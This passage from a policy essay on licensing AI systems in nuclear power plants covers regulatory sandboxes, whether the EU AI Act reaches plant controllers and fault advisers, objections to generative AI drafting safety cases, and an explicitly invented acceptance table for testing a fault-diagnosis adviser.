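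Companies have also asked NRC staff for sandboxes, in which a company and the regulator work through a proposed use of AI before the company applies for permission (Lamb, *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*). ONR had already piloted the approach in Britain and published the results in 2023. The Nuclear Energy Agency's exercise went further by building a mock safety case for an AI system that detects anomalies in a running plant, which participants examined over two workshops, as Nuclear News reported. A sandbox shows both sides which evidence is missing, but it cannot show that a particular adviser works, because the case is hypothetical.

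### Whether the EU AI Act covers plant control

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The Act does not exempt civil nuclear plants by name, but it does not cover an ordinary water-level controller or protection system, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

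It is less clear whether the Act covers a trained controller or a fault adviser. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A trained feedwater controller could meet the second condition, although its owner might argue that the protection system prevents the danger. The Act's preamble, however, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect it but are not needed for it to function. On that description, an adviser that warns of a dangerous fault looks more like a safety component than the controller that keeps the plant running. A license holder would be prudent to assume that both are covered until the authorities or a court decide otherwise. A tool that only searches documents is very probably not covered.

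A high-risk system must log events automatically, come with instructions that let users interpret its output, and allow people to oversee, override and stop it. These duties now apply from December 2027. They match the two goals well, but their detailed requirements are less strict than a nuclear investigation needs. For example, logs need to be kept for only six months. If an AI tool wrongly decided that a level sensor needed no recalibration and the sensor caused a shutdown eight months later, the log of that decision could already be gone.

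Bye asks when the Act's requirement for human oversight is met, and what it would require in a plant. A stop button and a screen would not help a crew that cannot tell when to press the button, though they might be legally sufficient.

### Who writes the safety case

Bye holds that safety requirements should not change with the technology. A designer should establish who will use the AI system's output and for what, base the tests on that use, and apply the same standard as for any other equipment. The NRC's conclusion about its regulations is consistent with this view. The principle protects the public by preventing fashionable technology from getting an easier route to approval.

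The principle of neutrality is harder to apply than it sounds, because the requirement can stay the same when the usual evidence for meeting it is no longer available. Reviewers can read a conventional program, but the three regulators doubt that existing checks can quantify all the errors in an AI system. Under a neutral rule, a regulator might therefore reject a trained adviser and accept a slightly less accurate one built from readable rules. That would be reasonable, and developers who cite the principle should be prepared for it.

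Several companies want to use generative AI to draft licensing applications, and Microsoft presented such a tool for small reactors at the NRC's 2024 workshop. Guerra and Khlaaf think these companies misunderstand what the documents are for. To write a safety case, engineers have to look for hazards, compare designs and work out why the chosen one is safe. The document records that understanding. If a model writes the text, a license holder can have the document without the understanding, although British principles require license holders to demonstrate that they understand and control the hazards.

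Human review does not fully answer this objection. People tend to trust computer output, and errors in fluent text are hard to see. Guerra and Khlaaf expect that a review careful enough to overcome both problems would take longer than writing the document without AI. They also cite a NASA literature review that found no substantiated evidence that language models can properly generate safety arguments.

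Some of their evidence is weak. They cite a test in which two now outdated models answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly, and contrast this with the "95–99 percent" reliability expected of nuclear systems. The two numbers measure different things, and 95 per cent would be far too low for a protection system, which would then fail once in 20 demands. Their comparison with programmers, whom AI made 19 per cent slower, rests on tools from early 2025. They also criticise a Microsoft demonstration in which the user asks the model to explain a picture from a licence renewal application, though a licensing engineer would presumably not need to ask.

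However, the main argument still holds if models improve. Suppose an application contains 2,000 factual statements, the AI gets 1 per cent of them wrong, and reviewers catch nine in ten of the errors, leaving two. If a better model makes a tenth as many mistakes, the expected number left falls to 0.2. But neither figure measures whether anyone at the plant can explain why the reactor shuts down at one water level and not another. Somebody will need that explanation when the plant replaces its level sensors or the reactor shuts down unexpectedly.

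For example, Bye tried to save time by giving Microsoft's Copilot the abstract of his paper and asking it to write the rest. The draft's main conclusion was that AI redefines operational boundaries, a claim he had quoted from a conference. When he thought it through, he disagreed, so he discarded the draft and wrote the paper himself. He caught the problem because he had his own views on the subject. An engineer who was new to the subject, or had a deadline the next morning, might have signed the draft.

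The regulator also faces tighter deadlines. A presidential order of May 2025 required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The NRC is also exploring AI for its licensing work, although Carusone wants staff to know how to check and challenge the output. If one model drafted an argument and another summarised it for the reviewer, the regulator could approve the argument even though no person had followed it from beginning to end.

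AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the federal government to prohibit generative AI in that process. A total ban goes further than the argument requires, because people still do the reasoning when a tool finds an old application or flags that two chapters give different values for the same pressure. A narrower rule would require the engineers who sign the safety case to write its central argument themselves and defend it in person.

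### An acceptance table for a fault adviser

Suppose a license holder wants to install an adviser that diagnoses 15 kinds of fault and recommends a response. The adviser is a small, frozen model that controls nothing and gives no diagnosis when the plant is in a state its training did not cover. Before the tests begin, the license holder and the regulator agree on which results would mean rejection, so that neither side can reinterpret a disappointing result afterwards.

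As in control-room validation, testing a few crews cannot show that mistakes are rare. If 12 crews all reject a wrong diagnosis, up to about 22 per cent of similar crews might still accept it, at 95 per cent confidence. Software tests are easier to run in large numbers. If the adviser correctly stays silent in 300 independent cases from outside its training, it might still wrongly give a diagnosis in up to about 1 per cent of such cases, at the same confidence level.

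A rule that allows no failures can reject good systems. An adviser that wrongly gave advice in only one case in 1,000 would fail the 300-case test about 26 per cent of the time. The supplier will want to try again, but repeated attempts weaken the test. An adviser with an error rate of exactly one in 100 has a 5 per cent chance of passing once, and a 22 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts with fresh cases. The license holder should therefore report every attempt, including the supplier's private ones.

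The criteria below are invented, and no regulator has adopted them.

| Claim | Evidence | Who judges it | Result that means rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews notice wrong advice | 12 licensed crews on a full-scope simulator, with right and wrong diagnoses mixed | Regulator's human factors staff | Any crew follows wrong advice past a plant safety limit, or more than two crews fail to question it |
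| Operators can predict the adviser | Pauses in which operators say whether it will give a diagnosis, and why | Regulator's human factors staff | Fewer than 80 per cent of answers are right |
| The adviser stays silent outside its training | 300 new cases from a team independent of the supplier | Regulator's software reviewers | It gives a diagnosis in any case |
| The plant stays safe if the advice is wrong | Fault analysis, and simulator runs with the worst plausible advice | Regulator's reactor safety staff | One fault can both mislead the adviser and disable the protection system |
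| The license holder can reproduce a diagnosis | Staff rerun 20 logged cases without the supplier's help | Regulator's inspector, who picks the cases | A record is missing, or any result differs |
| The license holder can find a correctable cause | Investigators get 60 days to find a fault hidden in a copy of the system | Independent team that hid the fault | They name the wrong cause, or only "model error" |
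| An update is safe to install | Comparison of old and new versions, case by case | License holder's safety committee; inspector checks a sample | The new version misses a serious fault that the old one caught |
| The signatories understand the safety case | Interviews without an AI tool | Regulator's lead reviewer | A signatory cannot explain a central claim or what would disprove it |

The hidden-fault exercise would probably be the hardest to pass, though its difficulty would depend on the fault. An investigator might find a wrong unit in the surrounding software within a day. If the independent team had mislabelled a tenth of the low-power leaks in the training data and retrained the copy, investigators might need dozens of retraining runs to find the cause. The exercise should include both kinds of fault, so that a license holder that can find only the software error learns, before installing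 the adviser, which failures it could not explain to the regulator.
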